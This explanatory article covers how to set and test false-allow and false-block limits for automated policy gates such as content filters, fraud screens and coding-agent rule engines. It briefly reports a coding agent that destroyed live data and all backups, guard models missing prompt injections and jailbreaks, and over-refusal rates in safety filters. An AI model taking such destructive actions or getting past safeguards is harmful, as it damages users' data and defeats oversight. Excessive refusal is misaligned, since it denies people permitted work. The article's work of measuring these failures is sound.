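# False-allow and false-block rates as release gates for automated policy decisions

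## What a release gate measures and decides

Many organisations use software to apply a written policy to individual cases. Banks screen payments for fraud this way, social networks remove posts that break their rules, and AI companies block requests for help with weapons. The software compares each case with the policy and decides whether to allow it, block it, or refer it to a person.

Older systems apply a policy indirectly, through a safety classifier, which is a model trained on thousands of labelled examples to judge whether a request, answer or action falls in a forbidden category. The classifier never receives the policy text. Newer systems read the policy itself. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents a model that takes the policy and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, so a developer can rewrite a rule without retraining the model.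 OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) describes an engine that also reads the policy, built for AI agents that write and run software. It scores each action the agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending data to an outside server, against every rule the user has switched on. Ordinary program code then turns the scores into a decision to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

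Any system that automates policy decisions will sometimes allow what the policy forbids and sometimes block what it permits. Before the system may act alone, someone has to decide how much of each error is tolerable and test whether the system stays within those limits. A release gate is the rule for deciding from the test results whether to release the system.

### The filter and the gate

Engineers use the word "gate" for two things. One is a filter, also called a guardrail or guard model, which acts on each case as it arrives. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes filters that inspect a request before a chatbot answers it and help decide whether to allow, block, log, route or escalate it. The other is a release gate, which applies to the system as a whole. It is a rule, fixed before testing, that sets the results a system must achieve before it may decide cases in a policy category. A policy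 category is a part of the policy, such as fraud or biological weapons, with its own definition, limits and test results.

Arize's *What Is Evaluation Gating?*, a guide from a company that sells testing software, makes the same distinction. According to the guide, a gate needs a place in the release process, criteria, an outcome, and a rule about who can override it. Arize warns that if any of these is left implicit, staff learn to re-run the check until it passes.

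The criteria must be set before the results are known, because anyone who sets them afterward can choose whether the system passes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) illustrates this with a system that answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 of the answers wrong. Its error rate on the answered requests is 0.5%, and its coverage, the share of cases it decides without a person, is 60%. The system passes if the maximum error rate is 0.6% and the minimum coverage is 55%, but fails if the maximum error rate is 0.2%.

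Meta uses such a gate for Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company hands enforcement to a new AI model only after the model has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all tests. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decide when to inform the police. The document mentions accuracy benchmarks but gives no figures. Its main criterion is also relative, so a model can beat a poor process and still wrongly allow an unacceptable amount of content. For a category where one mistake could be catastrophic, the gate also needs an absolute limit based on the harm each error does.

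### Two errors and their names

To measure the errors, testers need cases whose right answers they already know. The written policy, correctly applied, forbids a violating case and permits a legitimate one. The system can allow or block either kind of case, which gives four possible results.

| | System allows | System blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Violating case | false allow | correct block |
| Legitimate case | correct allow | false block |

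Each error rate belongs to one row of the table:

false-allow rate = false allows ÷ all violating cases

false-block rate = false blocks ÷ all legitimate cases

Cases that the system refers to a person stay in the denominators but count as neither error. A system that referred every case would therefore have false-allow and false-block rates of zero without reducing anyone's work, so a gate also has to include coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself.

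Neither rate means much alone, because software can reach a false-allow rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three commercial and open filters on the same medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost none of the harmless questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones. Testing with only harmful questions would not have distinguished Llama Guard from ShieldGemma, and testing with only harmless questions would have favored OpenAI's service, even though it missed more than half of the harmful questions.

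Filters differ partly because their thresholds are set differently. Most classifiers return a score, and the threshold is the score at which the system switches from one action to another. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more violating cases but also blocks more legitimate ones. A system with two thresholds can allow cases below the lower one, block cases above the upper one, and send those in between to a person. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article on fingerprint and face recognition from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that a reasonable setting for a phone would let a stranger's finger unlock it once in 10,000 tries and reject the owner's finger once in 100,000. At a busy airport or a prison, the same rate of wrong matches could cause many disruptions a day, so the operator would have to move the threshold.

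The two errors have different names in different fields.

| Field | Violating case allowed | Legitimate case blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and security alerts | false negative, miss | false positive, false alarm |
| AI models | false negative, miss | false positive, over-refusal |
| Social media | under-enforcement | over-enforcement |
| Biometric access control | false acceptance, false positive | false rejection, false negative |

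The last row reverses the statistical terms because "positive" only means that the system detected what it was built to detect. A fraud filter detects something forbidden, so its false positives are false blocks, whereas a phone's biometric lock detects its owner, so its false positives are false allows. The meaning varies even within biometrics. In NIST's examples, a false positive on a phone admits a stranger, while one in a police search of crime-scene fingerprints implicates an innocent person.

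"Acceptance" and "rejection" are also ambiguous. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, found that access control specialists used "false acceptance" when a sample wrongly matched another person's record, while writers on large identification databases called the same error a "false rejection". The terms differed because a match lets a person through a door but gets an applicant turned away from a benefits system open only to people who have not enrolled before. Mansfield and Wayman resolved the ambiguity by defining "acceptance" in relation to the user's claim.

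The meaning of "false positive" can reverse within a single product. Beno's engine offers 67 ready-made rules, and the main test covered 23 that describe hazards, such as permanent deletion, and four that describe permitted activity, such as inspecting files without changing them. A false positive on a hazard rule interrupts harmless work, while one on a permission rule can let through an action the user never meant to permit. Readers therefore need to know what the testers counted as positive before they can interpret a published "false-positive rate".

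### One million cases

Suppose that a system receives 1,000,000 cases and that the prevalence, the share of cases that are violating, is 0.1%. The system has a false-allow rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 0.5%, and it refers no cases to a person. This prevalence is realistic for a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and at 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content.

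Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 cases are violating. The system allows 50 of them and blocks 950. It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate cases, which is 4,995, for a total of 5,945 blocks. Precision, the share of blocked cases that were violating, is 950 ÷ 5,945, or about 16%. About five out of six blocks are therefore wrong, even though the system decides 99.5% of legitimate cases correctly.

With *p* for prevalence, *a* for the false-allow rate and *b* for the false-block rate, the general formula is

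precision = *p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*]

The numerator is the share of all cases that the system correctly blocks. The denominator adds the share that it blocks wrongly. Because *p* appears in both, precision changes with the traffic even when the system does not change at all:

| Prevalence | False allows per million | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
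| 0.01% | 5 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1% | 500 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95,000 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |

The bottom row matters when reading test reports because testers often use about as many violating cases as legitimate ones. A system with 99.5% precision on such a set will have 16% precision in live use at a prevalence of 0.1%. The two error rates carry over from the test to live use if the test cases resemble the live ones, but precision has to be recalculated for the expected prevalence.

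At low prevalence, precision depends almost entirely on the false-block rate. If the system in the example caught every violating case, precision would rise only from 16% to 17%. To raise it to 50%, the false-block rate would have to fall from 0.5% to just under 0.1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows the same effect for software that detects network break-ins. It assumes a small site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 entries for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still respond to the alarms.

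The same mistakes can also look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports the same wrongful removals as about one in ten of all removals and as less than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content that people produced. The first figure is one minus precision. The second is close to a false-block rate, since nearly all content is legitimate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) misstates the first measure when it says that at 98% to 99% precision, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removed items "were incorrectly identified as violating", where it means correctly.

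### Why one figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system decides correctly. It is 99.5% in the example, but a useless system that allowed every case without reading it would score higher, at 99.9%, because 999,000 of the million cases are legitimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns of this effect in tests of AI agents, and Google tells students in its machine-learning course to avoid accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

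*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) reports on a model that sorts the traffic of an AI service into harmless use and several kinds of attack. Harmless use made up 98% of the traffic, and the model's accuracy was 0.98. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an AI model out of its safety rules, it scored 0.01 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of violating cases caught. On distillation, where somebody queries a model in bulk to train a copy of it, F1 was 0.00. The model had learned to give both kinds of attack higher scores than other traffic. But the system always chose the most probable label, and with so much harmless traffic that label was almost never an attack. The poor detection, which the accuracy figure did not reflect, came more from the threshold than from the classifier.

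Reporting the two error rates separately solves this problem, but a rate pooled over all categories can hide a total failure in one of them. Suppose the 1,000 violating cases in the example are 990 fraud attempts and 10 requests for help with a biological weapon. If the system allows 40 of the fraud attempts and all 10 weapons requests, its overall false-allow rate is still 5%.

A filter can miss far more violations of one kind than of another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested one version of the filter Llama Guard and found that it missed 15% of a curated set of violations, with a false-block rate of 9%. It missed 46% of a set of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, with a false-block rate of 10%. Llama Guard was built to recognise harmful content, and this ability carried over only partly to attacks on agents.

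One remedy is to give every category equal weight in the average, however few cases it has. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) does this over 15 categories and recommends the method for tracking rare, critical threats. This helps, but if 14 categories have a false-allow rate of 4% and one has a rate of 100%, the average is about 10%, which a hurried reader could mistake for mild weakness everywhere. Weighting categories by frequency is a good guide to the volume of failures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates exposure by multiplying each category's failure rate by how often the category occurs in real conversations. One DeepSeek model failed to refuse 34% of the test requests about self-harm and 58% of those about sexual content, but its estimated exposure was hundreds of times larger for sexual content because such requests are so much more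 common. The same method would rank biological weapons near the bottom because hardly anyone asks about them. A gate for a high-risk category, where a single false allow can do severe or irreversible harm, therefore needs that category's own false-allow rate.

Averaging over rules can make false blocks look rarer than users find them. Beno tested one model, Jev 1.14, with short rule definitions. For the average hazard rule, the model raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the cases where the rule did not apply. But it checked every action against 23 such rules, and one alarm is enough to interrupt the agent. At least one rule fired on 77 of 252 harmless actions, or 30.6%. A gate should count errors in the unit that users experience, which here is the action.

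### Three outcomes for a category

The gate assigns each category separately to one of three outcomes: automatic decision, human review, or out of scope. Under automatic decision, the system allows or blocks each case without a person looking at it first. Under human review, a person decides each case, with or without the system's recommendation. The system does not decide cases in a category that is out of scope.

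Software teams use similar terms but mean something different by "review". Arize's gate can return "allow", "block" or "require review", and *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for chatbots that look up documents before they answer, returns "promote", "manual review" or "block". In both, review means that a person looks at the test results before the release goes ahead. Human review of a category means that people continue to decide the cases themselves. *AGO AI Quality Gate* has two features worth copying. Certain safety checks block a release even if somebody has mistakenly set them to report only, and a case without any test results counts as "not evaluable", never as a pass. If such cases counted as passes, a category that nobody had tested would appear to have an error rate of zero.

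Which errors people can correct also depends on which cases they review. If staff in the example checked only the 5,945 cases that the system marked for blocking, they could allow the 4,995 legitimate ones but would never see the 50 violating cases that the system had allowed.

A policy should state what it means by "out of scope", because the label can mean anything from blocking everything in a category to allowing nearly everything. It has at least three possible meanings. The organisation may block the category for everyone, open it only to users whose identity or profession it has verified, or leave the cases to another process. Meta does the last of these with milder violations. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes automated searches that concentrate on illegal and high-severity content, while for less severe violations the company relies more on reports from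 users. Posts in those milder categories can stay up until somebody reports them.

Blocking a whole category is the cautious choice for some categories, but not all. Among cases that the system recognises as belonging to the category, it reduces the false-allow rate to zero but raises the false-block rate to 100%. If 0.1% of users in the category are violating, it turns away 999 legitimate users for each violating one. In a category such as biology or computer security, many of those legitimate users will be researchers or defenders with good reason to ask.

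Blocking a category still requires a classifier to sort cases into it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured how well one classifier sorted reports of AI security incidents into the categories of a standard list. In the two best categories, 93% of the incidents it put there belonged there. In the worst, a narrow class of attacks on the databases that AI systems search, only 13% did. Blocking a category that a classifier recognises this poorly would mostly block cases that don't belong to it, and would miss cases that do belong but were sorted elsewhere.

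## Divide the policy into categories and set limits

People usually write policies for readers who can use their judgment. From a rule such as "the agent must not destroy the user's data", a tester cannot tell whether overwriting a file or moving it to the trash is a violation. Someone has to settle such questions before anyone can count errors, because until then these cases have no right answer.

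*CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that labels content under any policy it is given, and sets out a standard format for those policies: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and examples of borderline cases. Beno's rule on permanent deletion has a similar structure. It covers deleting files, database records or stored objects instead of moving them to a recoverable trash. Emptying the trash counts, and so does deleting a temporary folder, even if it is marked as safe in a code comment. A trial run that deletes nothing does not count, nor does a note that quotes a delete command. Overwriting a file with new content doesn't count either, because a separate rule covers it. Exceptions that refer to another rule keep a case from being counted in both categories or in neither.

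*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, automates part of this work by instructing a language model to turn official policy documents into numbered, specific rules. The instruction covers only prohibited behaviour. Measuring false blocks also requires knowing what the policy permits, so somebody still has to write the exceptions.

### Which cases belong together

Two kinds of case belong in the same category if the organisation would accept the same error rates for both. The most obvious reason to separate them is a difference in severity. For example, a marketplace that bans weapons can tolerate more mistakes with pocket knives than with explosives.

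Reversibility is another basis for the categories. Beno cites an incident in which a coding agent destroyed a company's live data and every backup in nine seconds. The recommended settings of Beno's engine roughly reflect how reversible an action is. They block permanent deletion and destructive database commands, prompt the user before an agent writes to a live database, and allow moves to the trash.

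It also matters who is harmed. Users can accept risks to their own files but not on behalf of other people, and the same settings block messages to other people and posts in public discussions. False blocks also harm people. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, which express pride or solidarity instead of contempt. All the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities. A single false-block rate for "hate speech" would hide this difference.

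Those posts also illustrate the last reason to split a category, which is how often legitimate cases look like violating ones. Where the same word can be an insult or a greeting, a system may be unable to meet a limit on false blocks that suits death threats. One of the systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its makers designed it for conversations with AI models and not for social media. WildGuard also returns no category with its verdict. Testers can still measure each category by sorting their test cases by hand, but in live use the software could not send slurs to a human reviewer and block threats automatically.

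Each category needs its own test cases and someone to maintain it, and each additional rule is another chance of a false alarm. A category is therefore worth splitting only if its two parts would have different limits or lead to different outcomes.

### Two thresholds from costs

One way to set the limits is to put a price on each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a case is violating, *A* the cost of a false allow, *B* the cost of a false block, and *R* the cost of a review by a person, whom the calculation assumes to be always right. Correct automatic decisions cost nothing. The expected costs of the three actions are then:

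allow: *pA*

block: (1 − *p*)*B*

review: *R*

Allowing is cheaper than review when *pA* < *R*, and blocking is cheaper than review when (1 − *p*)*B* < *R*. Solving each for *p* gives the two thresholds:

allow if *p* < *R*/*A*

block if *p* > 1 − *R*/*B*

Suppose that in a payment-fraud category a false allow costs $500, a false block costs $20 and a human review costs $2. The system should allow a payment if its estimated probability of fraud is below 2/500 = 0.4%, block it if the probability is above 1 − 2/20 = 90%, and send it to a person if the probability is in between.

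| Probability of a violation | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of blocking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $2 | $19.98 | allow |
| 0.4% | $2 | $2 | $19.92 | allow or review |
| 5% | $25 | $2 | $19 | review |
| 90% | $450 | $2 | $2 | review or block |
| 99% | $495 | $2 | $0.20 | block |

A payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent is probably legitimate, but allowing it would cost, on average, more than twelve times as much as having someone review it.

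Review is worthwhile only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires *R* < *AB*/(*A* + *B*), or about $19 with these costs. If a review costs more than that, the system should send no cases to human reviewers and use a single threshold of *B*/(*A* + *B*), here 3.8%, to choose between allowing and blocking.

All this assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that it is a true probability. For example, about 10% of the cases that score 10% should turn out to be violating. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested what happens when a developer relies on this assumption without checking it. They used several models, including some whose makers advertise calibrated probabilities, on six data sets covering harmful requests, attacks on agents and document search. They tried to keep the share of violating cases among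 the allowed ones below a fixed limit, between 5% and 50%, by setting the threshold equal to the limit. This would be enough with a perfectly calibrated score, but the share exceeded the limit in 42% of the combinations of model, data set and limit that they could evaluate, in the worst case by 73 percentage points.

### When a false allow costs a million

If a false allow instead costs $1,000,000 and the other costs stay the same, the threshold for allowing falls to 2/1,000,000, or 0.0002%. To allow a case automatically, the system would have to establish that the chance of a violation is below this threshold.

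No existing score comes close to that precision. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured the average gap between decision models' confidence and their accuracy, which ranged from 2.6% for the best-calibrated model to 26.6% for the worst. Even 2.6% is 13,000 times the threshold. Calibration could be better near zero than on average, but other results give little reason to expect it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the strongest safety classifiers it tested, but that their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the best-calibrated model. Qwen3Guard also had a high rate of wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a filter that reasons in writing before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, so a zero from such a filter means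 only that the content is probably fine.

Nor could an organisation realistically prove that a score was good enough. Messoudi and Mansar give the smallest number of allowed cases that can confirm a limit, supposing that none of them turns out to be violating:

*n* ≥ log *δ* ÷ log(1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the highest tolerable share of violating cases among those allowed, and *δ* is the accepted chance of wrongly approving a threshold. With *δ* at 10%, confirming an *α* of 0.4% takes 575 cases, and confirming 0.0002% takes about 1.15 million. Those 1.15 million cases must all be correctly labelled and resemble future traffic, even though attackers in this category have strong reason to try something new.

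The upper threshold doesn't depend on how harmful a false allow is, so the machine may still block cases above 90%. A person reviews everything below that, or the category goes out of scope. The classifier that sorts cases into the category needs its own limit, because a weapons request misclassified as chemistry homework is a false allow, and assigning a number to the harm of that error doesn't produce a limit anyone could verify.

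### Chow's rule and what came after

*Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints two papers on machines that read printed characters, in which the engineer C. K. Chow set out the reasoning behind the two thresholds. In 1957 Chow assigned a cost to each possible misreading, to each correct reading and to refusing to decide, and proved that the best system takes whichever action has the lowest expected cost. The costs could differ, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. His 1970 paper gave a simpler form, now known as Chow's rule, which rejects a case, for instance by sending it to manual inspection, when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the costs.

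When there are two possible answers and both errors are equally bad, the rule is symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error, so the system decides only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%. The thresholds of 0.4% and 90% follow from the same reasoning when one error is worse than the other.

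Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits this correction to Fumera and colleagues. Other methods set the two thresholds from error rates measured on real cases, without using the probabilities. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this approach is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real data.

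*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence supports either decision, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Chow's rule addresses only the ambiguous cases. A new kind of attack can get a confident score because the model has never seen anything like it, so a system also needs a way to recognise novel cases and send them to a person.

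### Limits instead of costs

The alternative to assigning costs is to set a maximum acceptable rate for each error. The basic version, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach, keeps one error rate below a limit and makes the other as small as possible. Tian and Feng (2021) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* that this approach doesn't require specifying costs.

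Two thresholds let the developer control both error rates. The developer lowers the threshold for allowing until the false-allow rate is within its limit, and raises the threshold for blocking until the false-block rate is within its own. People decide the cases between the two thresholds, and the minimum for coverage keeps the number of these cases from growing too large.

Assigning costs makes an organisation compare false allows with false blocks, and it lets the thresholds adjust to circumstances. If reviews become cheaper, for example, both thresholds move outward and more cases go to people. For card fraud, where a bank knows its losses, this approach is hard to improve on. The difficulty is estimating the costs. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of medical screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain that nobody can price precisely.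 Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the costs of an error and of a rejection may not even share a unit. The costs also often fall on different people. A false allow may harm a stranger and a false block may harm a customer, while the company pays for the review, and adding the three together treats them as interchangeable.

Setting a limit doesn't require anyone to put a value on each error, and an outsider can check the limit against a test result. But it can be arbitrary. Lowering the false-allow rate from 1% to 0.5% might double the number of legitimate users turned away, and the limit gives no way to judge whether that is worth it.

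Franc and colleagues proved that the two approaches lead to the same kind of strategy. Whether the goal is to minimise cost, maximise coverage under a risk limit, or minimise risk at a given coverage, the best strategy is to decide when the expected error is below some threshold and otherwise abstain. Every threshold therefore implies a cost per error. If a limit on false allows forces the threshold for allowing down to 0.01%, and a review costs $2, the organisation is acting as if a false allow cost 2/0.0001 = $20,000. If that figure seems far too high or too low, the organisation should reconsider the limit. A sensible division is to use costs where errors are frequent, reversible and easy to price, and to use fixed limits in high-risk categories, checking each limit against the cost it implies.

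A limit also has to specify its denominator. In the earlier example of a million cases, the 50 false allows were 5% of the violating cases but only 0.005% of the allowed ones. The system would fail a limit of "1% false allows" if the rate were calculated over violating cases, but pass easily if it were calculated over allowed cases.

### Write the limits down first, and name an owner

Limits, like the rest of the gate, have to be fixed before the test. Choosing a threshold from test data causes a similar problem, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Messoudi and Mansar also tried the obvious method, which is to take the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on a sample of labelled cases. On fresh cases it broke the limit 51.7% of the time, usually by a small margin. This is roughly as expected, since a threshold that only just passes on one sample has about an even chance of failing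 on the next.

The third method did much better. It fixed a list of candidate thresholds and their order before looking at the sample, then accepted thresholds one by one until a statistical test failed. It broke the limit in only 7.8% of the settings where it returned a threshold, but it often returned none. At a limit of 5%, it approved a threshold for just 10 of 47 combinations of model and data set. A developer who had not committed to the limit beforehand would be tempted to relax it when the method returned no threshold.

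The Amazon Web Services guidance page *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to record their final thresholds, the conflicts between them and the reasons for each choice, so that others can audit them. An entry for one category might read: at most 2% of violating cases allowed, at most 0.5% of legitimate cases blocked, and at least 70% of cases decided without a person, all at 95% confidence, under version 4 of the policy text.

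Each limit is a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, so its owner should be a named person who answers for that harm and can stop a release, such as the head of payment risk for fraud. The engineers who build the system know which error rates are attainable, but they should not set the limits, because their project succeeds when the system ships. Blocked users also need someone to represent them, perhaps whoever handles complaints and appeals, or the owner will face pressure from only one side. The owner may change a limit after a failed test, but should give a written reason and have the system retested on new cases, since everyone now knows the results on the old ones.

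### Wording changes both error rates

When a model takes the policy text as input, rewording a rule can change both error rates, even if the model and thresholds stay the same.

Beno's study, published in November 2026, measured this for coding agents. It used 2,643 synthetic tool calls, which are actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command or sending a message, and labelled them against 28 rules. Many were harmless actions built to resemble hazardous ones. The main comparison ran 23 models on cases kept aside for the test, first with a one-sentence definition of each rule and then with examples and counterexamples added. Detection, the share of hazards that the right rule caught, rose on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. False alarms fell on 21 of them. The results for the model Jev 1.14 were:

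| | Definitions only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected, per rule | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| False alarms, per rule | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Hazardous actions that every applicable rule missed | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless actions interrupted | 30.6% (77 of 252) | 4.8% (12 of 252) |

The difference between the second and fourth rows comes from the number of rules, since a false alarm on any of the 23 hazard rules interrupts the agent. If every rule had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.975²³, or 44%. The measured figure was lower, partly because the 2.5% also includes false alarms on actions that were hazardous under some other rule. Extra rules make missed hazards less likely, since an action that breaks two rules is missed only if both rules fail to flag it.

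Guaranteeing that at most 5% of harmless actions are interrupted requires the false-alarm rates of the 23 rules on such actions to add up to no more than 5%, or about 0.2% per rule on average. A limit of 1% per rule could allow interruptions on almost a quarter of harmless actions.

Beno also tested why the examples helped. Replacing the names of commands and tools with general descriptions changed detection by half a point or less on the ten strongest models, so these models were not just matching familiar words. The examples gave them information they had lacked about where each rule stopped. Six weaker models did rely on the names and lost 2 to 10 points without them.

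The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. AI models wrote all the cases and their labels. The labels followed the fuller version of each rule, so some of the "misses" under the short definitions may have been reasonable readings of an incomplete text. With only 252 harmless actions, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in interruptions runs from 13 to 41 percentage points. Beno also works for Agent Approve, which sells the policy engine, and used the study to choose the engine's models and default rules. Detection improved for 22 of the 23 models on 16 scenarios written later, but those scenarios were also synthetic.

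Independent work on content moderation supports the general finding. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) used an AI agent to research and draft fuller policies, which raised the average F1 score from 0.752 to 0.792 on one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 on another. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where short definitions were most open to interpretation.

However, adding words to a policy does not always help a model tell cases apart. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, one of the filters they tested, to say that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The filter blocked fewer legitimate posts largely because it had become more lenient overall, which is much like raising the threshold. Definitions made two of the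 other models less accurate. These were older models, but newer ones may have the same problem, because a short post often doesn't show who wrote it or for whom, and a definition can't supply those facts. Beno's task differs in this respect, since a command usually shows whether it deletes a file.

Testers therefore need to measure both error rates again after any rewrite, because a category's test results are valid only for the policy text they used. A rewrite that reduces false blocks may also increase false allows, and even changes that look cosmetic can matter. When Beno moved a set of general instructions from every question to a single place at the top, detection rose by 6.7 points on one model and fell by 11.1 on another, although the runs took place on different dates and other changes may have contributed.

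## Build the test sets

The two error rates have different denominators, so they need different test cases. Measuring the false-allow rate requires confirmed violating cases, and a random sample of live traffic contains too few. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 10,000 random cases include about 10 violations. Testers have to collect violating cases elsewhere and check that each one breaks the written policy.

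Random traffic supplies plenty of legitimate cases for measuring the false-block rate, but it also includes a few violating cases that can distort the result. In the earlier example of a million cases, the system blocked 5,945, of which 950 were violating. A tester who assumed that all the traffic was legitimate would report a false-block rate of 0.59% instead of 0.5%. For a better system with a true rate of 0.05%, the same assumption would give about 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. Testers should at least read the blocked cases and remove the violating ones.

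Random traffic also contains few legitimate cases that look like violations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Systems are most likely to block legitimate cases like this, so testers need a separate set of them.

### Easy cases, hard cases and the reported rate

Suppose a system blocks 0.1% of ordinary legitimate cases and 20% of look-alikes. If *h* is the share of look-alikes in the test set, the reported false-block rate is

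(1 − *h*) × 0.1% + *h* × 20%

| Look-alikes in the test set | Reported false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% |

Every row shows the same system, and real results for a single model also vary between test sets. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open AI models on several public collections of prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia text, 4.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 11.1% of those in OR-Bench. The last two collections consist largely of look-alikes.

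Whoever sets a limit on false blocks therefore has to specify which test set it applies to. The simplest approach is to report the false-block rates for ordinary cases and look-alikes separately, then average them, weighting each by its share of live traffic. If look-alikes make up 1% of live traffic, the system above has a live false-block rate of about 0.3%.

Violating cases also range from crude to well disguised. In a high-risk category, weighting them by frequency is a mistake because attackers can choose whichever wording works, so the gate should use the false-allow rate on the well-disguised cases.

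OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the tests that the company ran before releasing that model, keeps hard and representative prompts apart. The hard set consists of conversations based on real use in which earlier models had not answered well. OpenAI measured the share of answers that contained nothing its policy forbids:

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% |
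| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% |

OpenAI considers most of the falls too small to be statistically significant. The scores also say nothing about false blocks.

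For the representative estimate, OpenAI took anonymised conversations from recent live traffic, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy, compared with 17.8% of answers on the hard set. The figures differ by a factor of about 300, partly because the hard set is more difficult and partly because the smaller figure is a share of all conversation turns, many of them unrelated to harassment. The smaller figure therefore estimates how much forbidden content the model would produce. Neither figure measures how often the model would answer a violating request in live traffic.

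The representative method also has weaknesses. OpenAI first tried it in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and warned there that traffic changes over time and that testers cannot fully reconstruct a past conversation's setting. The users in those conversations were also responding to the older model, and might have asked the new one something else. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations, which is less demanding than proving that a category is within its limit.

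### Where the cases come from

No single source gives a fair picture of a category.

| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | failures that somebody noticed, and known methods | undetected violations and new methods |
| Expert-written cases | clear examples of the rule | slang, mistakes and confusing context |
| Synthetic cases | what the generating model writes easily | long or untidy inputs, and content the model refuses to write |
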